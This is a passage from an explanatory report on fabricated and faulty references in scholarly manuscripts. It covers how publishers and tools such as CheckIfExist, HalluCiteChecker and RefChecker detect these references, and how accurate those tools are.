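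Frontiers, an open-access publisher in Lausanne, built its own AI tool, which checks manuscripts on submission and flags references to irrelevant, retracted or nonexistent works. Elena Vicario, the publisher's head of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that around 5% of manuscripts show potential problems with references, and that some of the flagged references turn out to be fine. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.6% of published papers in *Nature*'s sample, because it combines three kinds of fault and includes false alarms. The share of Frontiers submissions with a nonexistent reference could be far below 5%, or above it if the tool misses many. The tool is presumably part of AIRA, the publisher's screening system, which runs more than 40 checks within seconds before peer review, according to the Frontiers page *Research integrity*.

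*The Lancet*, which published Topaz and colleagues' audit, also checks whether references exist. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor responsible for research integrity across the *Lancet* journals, described the process in July 2026 in 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* ("Asking about 'ghost references': a conversation with a deputy editor of *The Lancet*"). When a manuscript arrives, automated screening identifies duplicated content and references that it can't verify in existing databases. Other tools cross-check the references during editing, and if one looks doubtful, the editors investigate whether the work exists.

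Kleinert added that current tools can't always recognise highly realistic AI-generated references. She may mean references so close to a genuine record that the software accepts them as a match. Otherwise the limitation is a little puzzling, because an existence check searches for the work itself and should not find an invented one, however realistic the reference looks.

### One editor's method at a Taylor & Francis journal

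Alison Johnston, a political scientist at Oregon State University and co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* (*RIPE*), uses iThenticate to look for nonexistent references. Journals normally use this program to detect plagiarism. It compares a manuscript with a large collection of published text and highlights matching passages. Johnston looks for unusual or partial matches between the reference list and published bibliographies, then checks the suspicious entries by hand.

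The method works because researchers copy references in much the same form from paper to paper. A genuine reference to a well-known article should match entries in other papers' bibliographies almost completely. An invented one, such as the Schleider entry, is more likely to match in pieces, with the authors' names from one bibliography and the journal name from another. Johnston therefore finds a long match reassuring, although it would be a bad sign in a plagiarism check.

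Journals that already run iThenticate can check references without new software. Many get it through Crossref's Similarity Check service for member publishers, and Beilstein Journals runs it on every submission. Someone must still check unmatched references by hand, because a genuine article may be too new or too obscure for anyone else to have cited it. It is harder to notice a faulty reference that matches because several published papers already contain it. The wrong title for the AugMix paper, which Xu and colleagues found in sixteen papers, would probably pass.

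Johnston told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions because of fake references. If January was a typical month, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 16.5% to 33.5%. Even the lower end is more than three times the share of manuscripts that Frontiers flags, and Johnston had checked her cases by hand.

Part of the difference may come from the subject, since SSRN, which is mainly social science, also did worst in Yin and colleagues' audit. Frontiers may also set its tool to flag only the more obvious cases, to spare its staff false alarms. It is hard to say how unusual *RIPE* is without a second journal in the same field that uses the same method.

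Her figure doesn't describe Taylor & Francis as a whole, because the method is her own, and she says she began such checks only in 2025. In May 2026 a spokesperson for the publisher told Retraction Watch that it was investing in "technology, specialist staff and processes" to catch problematic citations, but didn't name a tool. One Taylor & Francis journal may therefore check references thoroughly while another doesn't check them at all.

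### Tools that test something else

Springer Nature has had an automatic reference checker since April 2025, but it tests whether references are relevant rather than whether they exist. The company's release *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025) says the tool analyses every reference in submissions to almost all of the publisher's journals and books. If it finds a number of irrelevant references, it passes the manuscript to the Research Integrity Group for manual inspection. A blog post from the publisher, *Harnessing technology to strengthen research integrity*, explains that the tool looks for citations that seem unrelated to the passage where they appear.

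A relevance check is unlikely to catch most invented references, because language models are good at staying on topic. In early 2026 Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, tried to find two references for a colleague and ended up checking an article's whole reference list. The article, in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, was about mental health after bowel diversion surgery. Twelve of its 14 references did not exist. Nobody has said whether the relevance checker screened this article, but an invented paper about bowel surgery would still be relevant to its topic.

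When Retraction Watch reported the case in March 2026, Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, said the publisher was "actively exploring" hallucinated references. He said the problem is more complex than it looks because authors write references in many ways and often leave out the DOI, and simple tools produce false positives. Springer Nature received over 3.1 million submissions in 2025, so even a tool that wrongly flagged one manuscript in a hundred would give its staff about 31,000 manuscripts a year to inspect needlessly.

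Springer Nature's exploration does not seem to have led to a routine check for nonexistent references by mid-2026. According to its page *Research Integrity*, which has figures up to June, automated checks on new submissions can look for duplicate submissions, retracted references and non-standard phrases, and can assess whether references are relevant. Editorial offices may then check citations and references in early proofs, apparently for anything missing or out of place. The page lists the automated checks only as examples, so Springer Nature could also be checking whether references exist, though omitting this would be strange after a spring of bad publicity about nonexistent references.

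On 13 November 2026, Elsevier announced that it was expanding Check Integrity, its system for screening submissions. It had also bought Clear Skies, a company that detects research misconduct, and would add the company's tool, Oversight, to the system. According to *Elsevier enhances research integrity capabilities with Clear Skies acquisition*, Check Integrity now examines manuscript text, citation patterns, authors' publication histories and networks of collaborators. The expanded version is available to "a number of journals", and the rest should get it over the coming months.

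The announcement doesn't mention a test of whether cited works exist. "Citation patterns" more naturally refers to who cites whom. For example, if a group of apparently unrelated manuscripts all cite the same few authors, a paper mill may have been selling citations along with the papers. But a manuscript with two invented references and no connection to a paper mill wouldn't show this pattern. Elsevier owns the *Lancet* journals, so at least some of its editors have a check for nonexistent references. It is unclear whether its thousands of other journals have the same check.

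Wiley's position is similar. Its software Edifix corrects, formats and links reference lists inside the company's submission system. NISO's *Wiley's Edifix Integrates Retraction Watch Database* (2023) reports that in July 2023 Edifix also began to warn users about retracted works. To link a reference, Edifix has to find the matching record, which is much of what an existence check does, so a reference that it can't link deserves a second look. But old books and reports also fail to link, and an editor who sees ten unlinked references has no particular reason to suspect that any were invented unless there is a warning in the software or the journal's instructions. Research Information's *Wiley adds AI image fraud detection to Research Exchange* reports that Wiley's publishing platform has more than 25 integrity checks, but the number alone doesn't show whether any of them covers nonexistent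 references.

In July 2026, Episciences, a French platform that hosts open-access journals, began automatically checking the references in all new submissions against the Problematic Paper Screener, a database by Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov. *Episciences Adopts Problematic Paper Screener as a Tool for Verifying Bibliographic References* (Magron, 2026) says that the database contains over a million entries, from articles written entirely by AI to sound articles that cite unsound ones, a category called "Feet of clay". The word "verifying" can be misleading here, because a reference that isn't in the database may still not exist. Authors, reviewers and editors can all see the results.

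Episciences also ran nearly 170,000 references from its existing manuscripts through the database. It found 226 of them there, or 0.13%, mostly in the "Feet of clay" category. The check flags only works on a list of bad papers, so references to nonexistent works pass and aren't counted in that figure. An editor could mistake a clean result for a sign that the references are real.

Other publishers have said less. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch in May 2026 that the publisher was "exploring options for system-wide reference integrity screening", so it had no such screening at the time. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, Sage and IEEE, a large publisher in engineering and computing, didn't answer the same enquiry before the deadline. Retraction Watch had given them little time, so the lack of replies is weak evidence about whether they screen references.

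### Why submission systems matter

Many journals license the software they use to receive manuscripts. One of the main products is ScholarOne Manuscripts, which belongs to Silverchair. Authors use it to upload their files, editors to invite reviewers, and reviewers to return their reports. A reference checker built into the submission system can run as soon as a manuscript arrives and show its flags on the page where the editor is working, so nobody has to take each manuscript to a separate website and bring back the results. A single integration also makes the checker available to journals from many publishers, including small ones that could not develop a tool themselves.

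Silverchair released the necessary interface, ScholarOne Relay, on 26 August 2025. Nine days later, Silverchair (2025) announced the first partners: Cactus Communications, Clear Skies, Signals and the STM Integrity Hub. They offered various integrity checks. Two partnerships that deal explicitly with nonexistent references followed in autumn 2026.

On 29 September, Grounded AI and Silverchair announced that Veracity would become part of ScholarOne's integrity checks. Hansen (2026), in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*, lists what editors are to get:

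- a comparison of the references with databases of retracted papers
- a check of DOIs, dates, authors and journal names
- warnings about sources that are difficult to verify
- a claim check, to see whether the sources support the text

ReviewerZero, a company in Boulder, Colorado, joined the Silverchair Universe on 22 October. According to *ReviewerZero Joins the Silverchair Universe* (Hansen, 2026), its software checks every reference in a new submission to see whether it is retracted, unverifiable or fabricated. It also recalculates statistics, compares tables and images for duplication, and checks the reviewers an editor invites. The software examines revised manuscripts too. If this includes the references, it would also catch errors introduced during revision.

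These are vendors' descriptions of their own products and call for some scepticism. For example, the first announcement says that checking will "eliminate metadata corruption". Software can flag a wrong DOI, but somebody still has to correct it.

The announcements show only that ScholarOne journals can get the reference check. It has an effect only if the journal or its publisher adopts it and an editor follows up on the flags. eWorkflow, a smaller submission system, said in May 2025 that Veracity would screen every manuscript, according to ALPSP's *eWorkflow partners with Grounded AI to integrate Veracity*, so journals on eWorkflow don't have to request the check.

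Even if adoption is rapid, error rates in papers from 2026 can't show whether the integration of Veracity into ScholarOne works. Biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to be published, so manuscripts that Veracity checked there at the beginning of October 2026 would mostly appear between January and April 2027.

### The shared services of STM and Crossref

Publishers also pool their screening through STM, an international association of academic publishers. Its Integrity Hub gives them shared cloud-based tools and, because many publishers take part, can detect when the same manuscript is submitted to several of them at once. According to an STM infographic (2026), more than 50 publishers have built the Hub into their workflow, and it screens 200,000 papers a month with 20 independent tools. The infographic is dated June 2026, but its data are from September 2025.

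At that rate the Hub would screen 2.4 million papers a year, fewer than Springer Nature alone received in 2025. Its main purpose is to detect paper mills, and it intercepts about 1,000 suspicious submissions a month, or 0.5% of what it screens. Some of its tools also examine references. STM's *Integrity Hub continues to gain momentum with inclusion of PubPeer database* describes one that compares a manuscript's references with PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss problems in published papers. Like the check at Episciences, it would probably miss nonexistent references, because a work that doesn't exist is unlikely to have attracted any comments. According to the Society for Scholarly Publishing (SSP), the Hub also arranged a pilot of software by Cactus that checks authorship, affiliations and citations, which may or may not include checking that the cited works exist.

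Hub membership is even weaker evidence of which checks a publisher runs than a ScholarOne licence is for a journal. STM explains that publishers enable third-party tools "at their discretion" and pay service fees that depend on how many manuscripts they receive. Two members may therefore run quite different checks. IOP Publishing uses both the Hub and Veracity, and Eggleton singles out the Hub's detection of duplicate submissions for praise. IOP checks references with a separate tool.

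Crossref's database is one of the first places that tools search to check whether a reference exists, so nearly all of them depend on it. Crossref also runs Similarity Check, a shared screening service for plagiarism, which helps with nonexistent references only if an editor uses it as Johnston does.

Elsevier has bought Clear Skies, which supplies the Hub and was one of the first partners of ScholarOne Relay, so some publishers now get part of their screening from a competitor. Elsevier says that Clear Skies will continue to serve its existing customers. The purchase makes little difference to existence checks, because most of these publishers would need another supplier for those anyway.

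### Tools for authors

Authors can find and delete a nonexistent reference more easily than anyone else because they know where it came from. Several tools now let them check their reference list before they submit it. Cabanac developed bibCheck with the CNRS, France's national research organisation, whose scientists can use it for free. Unlike the Problematic Paper Screener, bibCheck tests whether a cited work exists. It also tests whether the work has been retracted.

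Anyone can use CheckIfExist, which Abbonato (2026) describes as an open-source website that looks up references in several scholarly databases, including Crossref, and returns results immediately. Authors can paste in one reference or a whole list, ideally right before submission and after any reformatting by a chatbot.

Commercial reference checkers are beginning to serve authors as well as publishers. In March 2026 SciFlow, which runs an online platform for writing papers together, announced that authors and editors would be able to use Veracity on it. An author could see the same flags that an editor at IOP Publishing would see later. In China, the company AiScholar launched an "Integrity Hub" (unrelated to STM's) in July 2026 for individuals, institutions and publishers. *艾思科蓝上线“AI学术诚信检测平台”* (朱 [Zhu], 2026) reports that the hub compares references with several databases and also tests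 for AI-generated text, plagiarism and manipulated images. Industry insiders quoted in the article want the operators of such services to keep testing their accuracy and to handle unpublished manuscripts carefully, since a false accusation or a leak could harm an author more than a faulty reference.

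## How a checker decides whether a cited work exists

Grounded AI and other companies that sell reference checkers publish little about their methods, but researchers have released several open tools whose papers and documentation describe the procedure in detail. The software extracts the reference list from a manuscript, splits each reference into fields such as title and authors, follows the DOI if there is one, and searches bibliographic databases for the title. It then compares the reference with the closest record and assigns a status. Some tools pass doubtful cases to a web search, and a person has to check any that remain unresolved. The invented article attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz is a good test case for these steps because it lists real researchers and a real journal but has a DOI that doesn't work.

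### Extracting the reference list

The software first extracts each reference from the file as a separate piece of text. This is easiest with LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science, because authors usually supply a bibliography file that labels each reference's title, authors and year. XML, a format in which many publishers store articles, is also easy because tags mark where each reference begins and ends. Yin and colleagues could take the references straight from the bibliography files for the 60.9% of arXiv papers in LaTeX, and bioRxiv supplied XML records.

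References are much harder to extract from a PDF because it mainly records where each character goes on the page. For the other arXiv papers, Yin's team used GROBID, an open program that reconstructs references from a PDF. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that reads the text of the PDF, finds the reference section by rules of thumb, and rejoins references that run across a line or page break. On a recent MacBook Pro, this step took 6.2 of the 7.2 seconds the tool needed per paper.

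Many journals receive manuscripts as Word files, which keep the text in order, but most open tools can't read them. Of the five tools compared in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, only CheckIfExist accepts Word. To use any of the others, an editor has to convert the manuscript to PDF first, which creates the extraction problem.

Extraction errors are serious because they affect every later step. If a page break cuts a title in half, the search may fail however good the database is, and a genuine reference looks invented. Some errors, such as missing spaces, are easy to detect. English text has about one space for every five to seven characters. In *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), an audit of survey papers about AI, the software sets a reference aside as "unknown" if spaces make up less than 10% of it, as in "ProbingClassifiersPromisesShortcomings". But a title cut in half passes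 this test if its remaining spaces are intact.

### Splitting each reference into fields

The software then has to identify the title, authors and other fields in the text. Citation styles differ in the order of the fields and the punctuation between them, so fixed rules often cut a title in the wrong place. HalluCiteChecker uses a small trained model that gives each word one of 18 labels, such as author, title, journal or pages, and keeps only the title.

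Other tools use an LLM, which generally handles complicated reference lists better but may return different fields when it reads the same reference twice. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detector* that these differences can change the search, and sometimes the final status, in the AtomGPT reference checker, which they tested. An LLM may also add details that the author never wrote. Russinovich notes in the documentation for *RefChecker*, another open tool, that GPT-4o may hallucinate DOIs at this step, so a checker can itself introduce false details into a reference. Xu and colleagues limit the risk by splitting references with GROBID first and using an LLM to split them again only if every search has failed.

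### Following the DOI

If the reference has a DOI, the software looks it up and gets either a record or an error. An error, as with the Schleider reference, is a good reason for suspicion, but a genuine reference can also produce one if somebody mistyped the DOI or the PDF extraction cut it short. A missing DOI is even weaker evidence. Crossref holds more than 1.8 billion references, and over 698 million of them, nearly two in five, don't specify one, according to *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (Guenci, Heibi and Parravicini, 2025). *MagTrace* (2026), a study that checks the citations in answers about magnetic materials, therefore tests separately whether the identifier works and whether the paper exists.

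A working DOI doesn't prove that a cited work exists, because it may belong to a different paper. Mohammad Samar Ansari calls this "identifier hijacking" in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 fabricated references from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and found it to be the main fault in four of them. One reference credits "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" to Alex Wang and four others and gives a valid arXiv number, but the number belongs to a paper with a completely different title and other authors. A reviewer who clicks on the link sees a genuine paper and may not notice that it is the wrong one.

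A checker has to retrieve the record behind the identifier and compare its title and authors with the reference. İlter's first pipeline skipped this step and gave a full score to any reference whose DOI led to a working page, so an invented reference with a hijacked DOI would have counted as valid. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool mainly for checking claims, is much stricter. It downloads the cited paper and compares the title on the first page with the one in the reference.

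### Searching for the title

Next, the software sends the title to one or more databases and gets back a few candidate records. A search engine usually returns its closest matches even if none of them is right, so getting results doesn't show that the cited work exists. For the Schleider reference, the candidates would probably include the authors' real papers on single-session interventions.

A cited work may exist even if a database has no record of it. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, that Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine, and that OpenAlex has the broadest coverage but metadata of varying quality. Many tools therefore search several sources in turn. Xu and colleagues' software looks first in its own saved results, then in a local copy of DBLP (an index of computer science publications) and in Google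 Scholar, and finally on the open web.

A search can also fail for technical reasons. Semantic Scholar limits how many requests a user can send. If the AtomGPT checker exceeds that limit, it gets no candidates and gives the reference a score of zero, so a genuine reference looks the same as an invented one. A tool that recorded failed searches separately from searches that found nothing could retry the failed ones later.

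Some databases also list works that don't exist. Google Scholar has entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found one for a supposed 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to computer chips. They could find no such paper, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. The wrong title for AugMix has 220 citations in Google Scholar. The error may come from OpenReview, a conference reviewing website whose "cite" button returns that title. Yin's rule of accepting any title that several papers have cited correctly accepts genuine works that no database indexes, but it would probably also accept the wrong AugMix title.

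### Measuring how similar two titles are

Most of these tools compare titles by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. Four edits matter more in a short title than in a long one, so the tools divide by the length of the longer title. İlter's version of the formula gives a score from 0 to 100:

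similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer title)

Suppose an author cites "Attention is all you need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most LLMs, as "Attention is what you need". Turning "all" into "what" takes three substitutions and one insertion, so the edit distance is 4. The longer title has 26 characters, including spaces, and the score is

100 × (1 − 4 ÷ 26) = 84.6.

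Now suppose the reference gives the title as "Attention is not all you need". Adding "not" and a space also takes four edits, but the longer title now has 29 characters:

100 × (1 − 4 ÷ 29) = 86.2.

The harmless misquotation scores lower than a title that means the opposite and could well belong to another paper. The formula only counts characters, so any threshold low enough to accept the misquotation also accepts the title with the opposite meaning.

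The score also depends on how a tool prepares the text, so a threshold of 85 can give different results in different tools. CheckIfExist converts titles to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits. If that includes removing spaces, the two scores become 81.8 and 87.5.

Shortened titles score especially low. Xu and colleagues eventually traced a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" to a real paper. The title in the reference has 42 characters, while the real title has 150. At least 108 characters are missing, so the score can't be higher than 28, even though the authors and the conference are correct.

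### Choosing a threshold

To turn scores into statuses, a tool needs at least one threshold. İlter's first pipeline has two:

| Best title score | Status |
|---|---|
| 85 or more | Valid |
| From 50 to just below 85 | "Sloppy": a real work with faulty details |
| Below 50 | "Phantom": no such work found |

Moving either threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. With the upper threshold at 85, the pipeline accepts "Attention is not all you need" as a match for the 2017 paper, which is a miss if the author meant a paper that doesn't exist. Raising it to 90 prevents this, but also denies "valid" status to more genuine references with small errors. The lower threshold separates careless citations from apparently invented ones. The wrong AugMix title scores about 58 against the correct one, so it is fairly classed as sloppy. The twin-systems reference is classed as a phantom,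 which is a false alarm. Reducing the lower threshold to 25 might prevent this, but would also class many invented titles as "sloppy" references to real papers with similar titles.

Xu and colleagues use a single threshold of 90. In published papers, 0.4% of references scored 90 or less, mostly because of typing errors, hyphenation and faulty text recognition. If a paper has 40 genuine references, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%.

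They also report that 50.3% of the references written by LLMs scored 90 or less, and treat this as support for the threshold. This is weak evidence because those references included both real and invented works, and the figure doesn't show how many of the invented ones scored above 90. They also manually checked 400 accepted references from the same experiment and found that all were valid, which is better evidence.

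Another option is to leave a gap between the thresholds for accepting and rejecting a match. The answers in *MagTrace* contained 589 different citations, and for 41 of them (7%) the closest title was too similar to reject and too different to accept. The researchers left these out of the scoring. A journal can't set such cases aside, because it has to decide whether to print each reference.

### Comparing the authors

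Tool developers disagree about how much the title should count. Sakai and colleagues compare only titles, because authors' names are often shortened to initials or replaced by "et al.", journal names are abbreviated in many ways, and page numbers may be missing. Neralla and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion after running the AtomGPT checker on the same 100 invented references that Ansari had analysed. Among the 28 that the tool classed as "partial" matches, the average title score was 93.6 and the average author score only 8.1. The two positions are compatible, because the title is the best way to find a record, and comparing the authors is then the best way to check that it is the right one.

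The AtomGPT checker combines its scores as follows:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The author score is the percentage of cited authors whose surnames appear in the record. A total of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". This formula could rate the invented Schleider reference "partial" because its authors are real. If the closest record were a genuine paper by the same three people in another journal, with an assumed title score of 60 and journal score of 0, the total would be 36 + 25 + 0 = 61.

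Missing fields can inflate a reference's score, because the software uses the title score in place of the author or journal score when it can't identify the authors or the journal. One invented reference had a title score of 100, an author score of 33.3 and no journal, so its total was 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3 and the tool verified it. If the tool had counted the missing journal as zero, the total would have been 68.3, or "partial". But that rule would also lower the scores of genuine references whose journal the software failed to recognise. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving more weight to authors, or not verifying any reference with a poor author match, but they haven't tested these changes.

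Stricter author checks also produce more false alarms. The sample output in RefChecker's documentation includes an error raised because a reference lists the first author as Minh-Thang Luong and the database lists Thang Luong, which are two forms of the same person's name.

### What the final status means

A checker's status label is most useful if it shows why a reference failed. *RefVerifier* distinguishes references that it cannot validate, such as unpublished manuscripts, from suspicious ones, whose title and authors contradict the record. A contradiction is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search, because a search can also fail when the database is incomplete. If a tool labels both cases "not found", the editor can't tell them apart.

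A suspicious reference is usually not fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that most suspicious references had mismatched details, legitimate variants or ordinary irregularities, and manual checks confirmed 30 as hallucinated. For student dissertations, Ali and Elawady (2026) propose in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* that every reference that fails the check be reviewed manually instead of rejected automatically. Manual review takes a lot of work on a large scale. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to review the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged.

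### Three designs

CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker and RefChecker put these steps together in different ways.

| | CheckIfExist | HalluCiteChecker | RefChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | PDF, Word, BibTeX or pasted text | PDF | PDF, LaTeX, BibTeX, plain text or arXiv number |
| Where it searches | Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, live | Stored copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, then the web |
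| What it compares | Title, authors, journal, year | Title | Title, authors, year, venue, identifiers |
| What leaves the computer | References, to the databases | Nothing | References, to the databases and an LLM provider |
| Time or cost | At least 0.8 seconds per reference | 7 to 35 seconds per paper | About $0.04 per paper in one large scan |

CheckIfExist first requests three candidate matches from Crossref. If the best one scores below 70, or if any of its details don't match the citation, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compares the author lists from all three databases. It adds 10 points to the score if at least two authors appear in every list. It reports doubtful names as possibly fabricated.

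In Abbonato's published pseudocode, an author is suspect if any of the three lists lacks the name. Taken literally, this means that if OpenAlex doesn't have a genuine paper, all of the paper's authors are suspect. The text of the same article describes a milder rule, under which a name is suspect if at most one source contains it, so the actual software may flag fewer names.

CheckIfExist deducts heavily for wrong authors, as in Morley's example of the fat-cell paper credited to the wrong three people. When the title matches well but the authors don't, the tool subtracts half of the missing author score from the title score, which here gives 100 − 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50. It then subtracts 20 points for the author mismatch and at least 10 for each of the three fabricated authors, which brings the score to zero. The paper exists even though the reference is corrupted, so an editor shouldn't treat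 a low score as proof that the cited work was invented.

**HalluCiteChecker** compares only titles, so it would accept a reference like that if the paper were in its databases. It would probably flag this one anyway, but only because a paper on fat cells is unlikely to be in its default databases. These cover computer science and related fields, and one of them, the ACL Anthology, contains only research on language processing. Users can add other databases, and a medical journal would certainly have to.

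Because the tool searches a stored copy of the databases, it works without an internet connection, and nobody has to upload a confidential manuscript. It also uses no generative AI, which some conferences forbid in peer review. Conference organisers can give authors and reviewers the same copy so that they all get the same result, whereas the results of a live search can change from week to week. However, a genuine paper that appeared after the copy was last updated will look nonexistent.

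RefChecker first selects references for closer inspection if it can't find them in any of its five databases, if their DOI or arXiv number belongs to a different paper, or if a web address in them is broken or wrong. It also selects references with at least three authors if fewer than 60% of the names match. It doesn't select a reference just because the year is wrong or the conference name is written differently.

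An LLM then searches the web for each selected reference. It has to find a page dedicated to the work, not just an entry in another paper's reference list. This rule should exclude works like the hardware-Trojan article that exist only as citations. The documentation gives the example of a supposed 2019 paper on pruning neural networks by Shuang Li and Yifan Chen. The search didn't find the paper, and it wasn't in the conference proceedings, so RefChecker rated it a likely hallucination.

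If the LLM classifies the work as probably real, RefChecker compares the title, authors and year that the LLM found with those in the reference, so the LLM's classification can't clear a reference on its own. The documentation describes no comparable test for works that the LLM classifies as probably not real. If the search finds nothing, the reference stays suspicious, and RefChecker may flag a chapter in an old book as a likely hallucination because nobody has put it online.

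How well this works depends on the LLM. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 web search and asked them to judge a mixture of valid and invalid references. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Newer models seem to be much better. In Ali and Elawady's small pilot from October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten nonexistent references and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine.

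In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem used RefChecker to audit the proceedings of four computer science conferences. They counted only nonexistent works and substantial author mismatches as failures, and ignored differences in year, venue or publication status. One scan cost only about $0.04 per paper, probably because most references never reached the LLM. At that price, checking all of Springer Nature's 3.1 million submissions from 2025 would have cost about $124,000, far less than the staff needed to review the flagged references.

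### An audit that mostly measured its own errors

The first version of İlter's audit, from January 2026, shows how easily these steps can fail together. It covered 5,514 references in 50 arXiv survey papers on LLMs and generative AI.

| Status | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2,259 | 41.0% |
| Sloppy | 536 | 9.7% |
| Unknown | 1,780 | 32.3% |
| Phantom | 939 | 17.0% |

The paper attributed 737 of the phantom references (78.5%) to faulty text extraction from PDFs and 154 (16.4%) to broken DOIs. Only 48 (5.1%) were likely inventions, which is 0.9% of all the references. This breakdown didn't support İlter's reading of the 17% as evidence that nearly one reference in five didn't lead to a source and that AI tools were damaging the scientific literature.

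Even this breakdown was partly guesswork. The pipeline put phantoms with a best title score between 25 and 50 in the extraction group, and those with lower scores among the likely inventions. But a search engine returns the most similar titles it has, so an invented title can easily score above 25. A real title can also score below 25 if extraction damages it badly enough.

The broken DOIs are no better as evidence. İlter suggested that AI tools had remembered the right titles and guessed the identifiers, but 29 of these DOIs stopped after "10.48550/ar", presumably because a line break had split "arXiv". The 154 references also had an average title score of exactly 0.0. Even unrelated titles normally share a few letters, so the pipeline apparently never compared these references' titles with anything.

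The flat trend should have been another warning that the software might be causing the errors. The phantom rate rose by only 0.07 percentage points a month between September 2024 and January 2026, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. If the errors came from the software, one would expect a constant rate, since PDFs were as hard to read at the beginning of the period as at the end. İlter instead interpreted the trend as an equilibrium between AI-assisted writing and reviewers' limited capacity. Yin and colleagues, who also examined arXiv papers, found that unmatched references had been increasing rapidly since mid-2024.

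İlter calls 17% a likely lower bound and calculates that the rate would be 26.7% if 30% of the "unknown" references were also phantoms.

İlter later audited the references again and retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* None of the 939 references that the first pipeline had classed as phantoms were fabricated. The new audit found only 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), and such references can pass checks of both title and identifier. If any of the 13 were in the original sample, the first pipeline had classed them as valid, sloppy or unknown.

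## How often the tools are right

Recall is the share of faulty references that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine references that it flags. An editor acting on the flags also needs to know their precision, the share that are correct. Precision depends on both rates and on how common faulty references are, so a tool that does well in a test can still give an editor mostly false alarms.

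### Five open tools and 104 references

In July 2026 Fidan Badalova and Philipp Mayr, of the GESIS institute for the social sciences in Cologne, published a comparison of five open tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. They checked all 104 references in three scholarly documents by hand, found 33 problematic, and ran the tools on the same references. CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker and RefChecker work as described above. Hallucinator looks for each reference in about ten databases, including PubMed, and HalRef checks whether the title, authors and year match across four databases.

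| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Recall | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

HalRef flagged genuine references slightly more often than problematic ones, so its flags were no use in this test. About half of the other four tools' flags were right, which is only modestly better than the 32% expected from picking references at random.

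The test is too small to rank the tools. RefChecker beat CheckIfExist by one reference, and the 95% confidence interval for HalluCiteChecker's recall runs from about 38% to 72%. Even that interval is too narrow, because 26 of the 33 problematic references come from one document, and any peculiarity in its formatting would affect most of the results.

Badalova and Mayr's "problematic" category also covers much more than nonexistent works. It includes wrong titles, mismatched authors and journals, faulty DOIs, references they couldn't verify, and confusion between preprints and published papers. HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so it can't detect when a real paper is cited with the wrong authors. Its recall for invented works alone is probably higher than 55%.

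Some of the tools were probably also used on documents they weren't designed for. HalRef is designed to read either a bibliography file or a PDF in the two-column template of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and HalluCiteChecker's default databases mainly cover computing, physics and mathematics. The article doesn't give the fields or layouts of the three documents. If they were social-science papers, for example, both tools would have been at a disadvantage.

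### What happens when faulty references are rare

Nearly a third of the references in this test were problematic. In the published literature, Yin and colleagues' estimates of nonexistent references range from 0.21% on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references, roughly 250 manuscripts with 40 references each, and 50 of them (0.5%) are faulty. With Hallucinator's rates from the test, it would get

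correct flags = 50 × 29/33 ≈ 44

false alarms = 9,950 × 28/71 ≈ 3,924

precision = 44 ÷ (44 + 3,924) ≈ 1.1%.

The staff would have to check 90 flagged references for each faulty one, and the tool would still miss six. It would raise about 16 flags per manuscript. At the pace of Xu and colleagues' research assistants, sixteen people would need about a month and a half to review all the flags.

When faults are rare, precision is roughly the share of references that are faulty, multiplied by recall and divided by the false-alarm rate. CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker and RefChecker would therefore also have a precision near 1%, although their recall ranges from 55% to 97%. Halving Hallucinator's false-alarm rate would double its precision, while perfect recall would raise it only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

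The example mixes two definitions because it applies rates for all problematic references to a base rate for nonexistent ones. A journal that also wants to correct wrong authors and DOIs has more to find. If 5% of its references had a problem of any kind (a hypothetical figure), Hallucinator's precision would still be only about 10%, or nine false alarms for every useful flag.

### Ways to reduce false alarms

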